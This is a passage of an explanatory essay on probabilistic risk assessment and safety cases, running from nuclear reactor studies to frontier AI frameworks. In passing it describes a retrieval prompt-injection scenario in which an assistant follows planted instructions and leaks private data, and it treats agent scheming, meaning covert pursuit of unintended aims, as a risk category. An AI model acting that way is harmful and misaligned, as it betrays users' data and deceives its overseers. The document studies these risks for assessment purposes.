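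Udall asked for a review, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the stated margins of error were much too narrow. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study was probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

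The regulator eventually made the method a major part of its work, alongside engineering judgement. An analyst can use a tree to find the safeguard that most needs improving even if the total is uncertain. For example, halving the employee's error rate halves the loss from fake invoices, whether the original figure was 0.1 or 0.3 a year. But it barely reduces total losses if most of them come from changed bank details.

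### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to general-purpose AI systems. Assessors go through a long list of a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could harm. They work forwards from a capability to possible harms and backwards from a harm to its possible causes, which can expose paths that one direction alone would miss.

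One example is an assistant that looks up answers in a company's files. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it while answering a question and follows them, sending private data to an outsider. Assessors then use the chain rule to estimate the probability of harm. In a simple case, they multiply the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm.

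Assessors can use test results as evidence for a step. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for instance, assessors consider how closely the test resembled real use before choosing their own estimate. They then place the likelihood in one of nine bands, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, and the severity in one of six bands.

Bands avoid false precision, but uncertainty still multiplies across steps. If assessors know the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Team members make separate estimates, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and use the highest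 estimate that remains.

Taking the highest estimate protects against complacency but can overstate the risk at every step. The final report card can understate the overall risk, because it shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group instead of combining them. If ten independent scenarios each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%, but the report card would show 5%.

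Wisakanto and colleagues had not validated their method's estimates when they published it. Their workbook was an early version in its first user tests. Risk experts had reviewed the method and liked how it breaks scenarios into steps, but the paper reports no comparison of its estimates with later events. It describes validation as a "significant hurdle" because rare or unprecedented harms leave so little data. Researchers could start by testing the method on harms common enough to count, such as leaks of private data. Bad results would be a strong reason to doubt that assessors can estimate catastrophes, though good results would not prove that they can.

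### Safety cases and how doubts add up

In a safety case, the chain of reasoning leads to the claim that a system is acceptably safe, so a weak link is a reason to doubt its safety. A weak link in a chain leading to harm is a reason to doubt the danger instead.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a case about cyberattacks. It claims that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this:

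- Monitoring detects any new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within the next five days.
- They take the system offline within one day of finding that it is no longer acceptably safe.

The times add up to seven days only if nobody pauses between the steps. Barrett and colleagues state this condition as a side-claim. Adding it makes the argument valid and gives critics a specific claim to challenge, for example by pointing out that nobody may be available to start the update on a weekend.

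Each of the three claims needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if the drill resembles a real emergency. One objection is that staff under pressure might not follow the procedure. The seven-day claim therefore depends on seven things: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the condition that nobody pauses.

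Barrett and colleagues combine confidence in these parts in two ways. The first multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the parts are independent. The second, Adams's uncertainty bound, subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100% and holds however the parts are related. With some made-up probabilities, the first method gives 20% confidence in the claim, and the second gives a lower bound of zero. For 95% confidence in the claim, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3% by either method. With 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%.

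These calculations can give an improved argument a lower score, because replacing a vague claim with two precise ones adds another number to multiply. The designers of the method, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, let users adjust the result by hand and advise using the scores to compare arguments, not as absolute probabilities. Many safety engineers are more sceptical. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

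Low confidence in a safety case also does not imply a high probability of harm. A developer may be only 20% sure that it can shut a system down within seven days, yet harm might not follow, because the shutdown might take eight days or no attack might occur. A second argument based on different evidence could raise confidence in the safety case, but if both arguments rely on the same staff and budget, one round of cuts could undermine both.

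### Dividing a limit on harm

A safety case can also start with a limit on the probability of harm and divide it among the possible causes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does this for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The company wants three months of using the agent to carry less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm, which includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million.

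| Cause of harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| – Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| – Scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims the company did not intend | 1 in 40,000 |

Two limits of 1 in 40,000 add up to 1 in 20,000. The sum is a valid upper limit even if mistakes and scheming are related, because the chance that at least one of two things happens can never exceed the sum of their chances. But it covers every harmful scenario only if each one belongs to one of the causes. Barrett and colleagues assign a scenario with several causes to the main one, and acknowledge that they have not tested this rule on mixed cases.

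The equal split is a choice about how to divide the limit, not an estimate of how likely each cause is. The company could instead allow 1 in 25,000 for mistakes and 1 in 100,000 for scheming, which also add up to 1 in 20,000. The paper does not derive the overall target of 1 in 10,000 either.

Evidence that the agent meets its limits is much harder to get. To show with 95% confidence that mistakes cause unacceptable harm in fewer than 1 in 40,000 three-month periods, the company would need about 120,000 periods without such harm, or 30,000 years. It could instead divide the path to harm into steps that it can test. If the agent introduces a dangerous fault in 1 period in 40, the company misses 1 such fault in 50, and 1 missed fault in 20 hurts someone, multiplying these rates gives 1 in 40,000.

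Testing a miss rate of 1 in 50 is feasible, since finding all of about 150 planted faults would be enough. But the planted faults would have to be as hard to find as real ones, which for scheming means faults a capable system was trying to hide. The steps could also share a cause, as with the reactor pumps. In the fictional case, the company has yet to gather most of this evidence, so its managers are deciding only whether to pay for more work, not whether to use the agent.

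### Links that do not join

Test results for separate steps also have to fit together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for two links is not automatically good evidence for the chain. The paper suggests using five features to describe where one study ends and the next begins: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differs between the two studies, someone has to supply evidence that the difference does not matter.

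In one of his hypothetical examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for its own sources. The reviewed memos may still be unreliable, because the test did not require any searching and the lawyers checked only for citations that did not exist. If the product overlooks a decisive case in 20% of its searches, one memo in five can have a serious defect even though both results are correct.

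Similarly, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented information) because the tools searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of answers from two of these tools.

A join can fail even when all five features match. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos and the same lawyers check them all. The system with the higher test score makes fewer errors, but most of them are relevant cases it left out, which are much harder to spot than the invented citations that make up most of the other system's errors.

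| | Defective drafts | Caught by lawyers | Defective final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring system | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Low-scoring system | 30 | 29 | 1 |

The lawyers catch 36 of the 40 defective drafts, or 90%, but the calculation needs a separate catch rate for each system. Applying the average to both would predict one defective final memo from the high-scoring system and three from the other, when the high-scoring system actually has more.

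A law firm could avoid the problem by checking a sample of its own final memos for every kind of serious error. This would show whether its procedure works, but not whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general. When nobody can observe the final outcome, researchers have to justify each link between steps. For example, Chen and colleagues' estimate of how many votes a chatbot could win still needs evidence that people who answer an advertisement are as persuadable as paid participants.

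### Which chains companies track

AI companies have to decide which possible harms deserve this much work. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

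Google DeepMind's framework from the same year similarly starts with the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifies what a model would have to be able to do to make each path possible. But looking for a pathway does not settle how strong its links must be, and the two companies reached different conclusions about persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it under its framework in April 2025, leaving it to other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

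Requiring only an identifiable pathway would let in too many claims. Anyone can write out the election chain in five steps, and a determined author could do the same for almost any capability. Such a chain shows at most that the harm can happen, so the decision to accept a claim has to rest mostly on the other criteria.

The requirement can also exclude real risks, because nobody can identify a pathway they have not thought of. In Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack case, developers cannot test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so they rely on monitoring, which might not recognise the attack either. Gradual harms are also easy to miss. If people slowly hand over important decisions to AI, there may be no single dangerous capability to measure. The hiring chain fails OpenAI's test for a different reason. The harm to each person is too small, no matter how likely it is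 or how many people it affects.

Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most. A company could answer part of this criticism by publishing the pathways it rejected and its reasons. Outsiders could then see whether it dismissed a pathway because a link was weak, the harm was too small, or it had no way to measure the capability.
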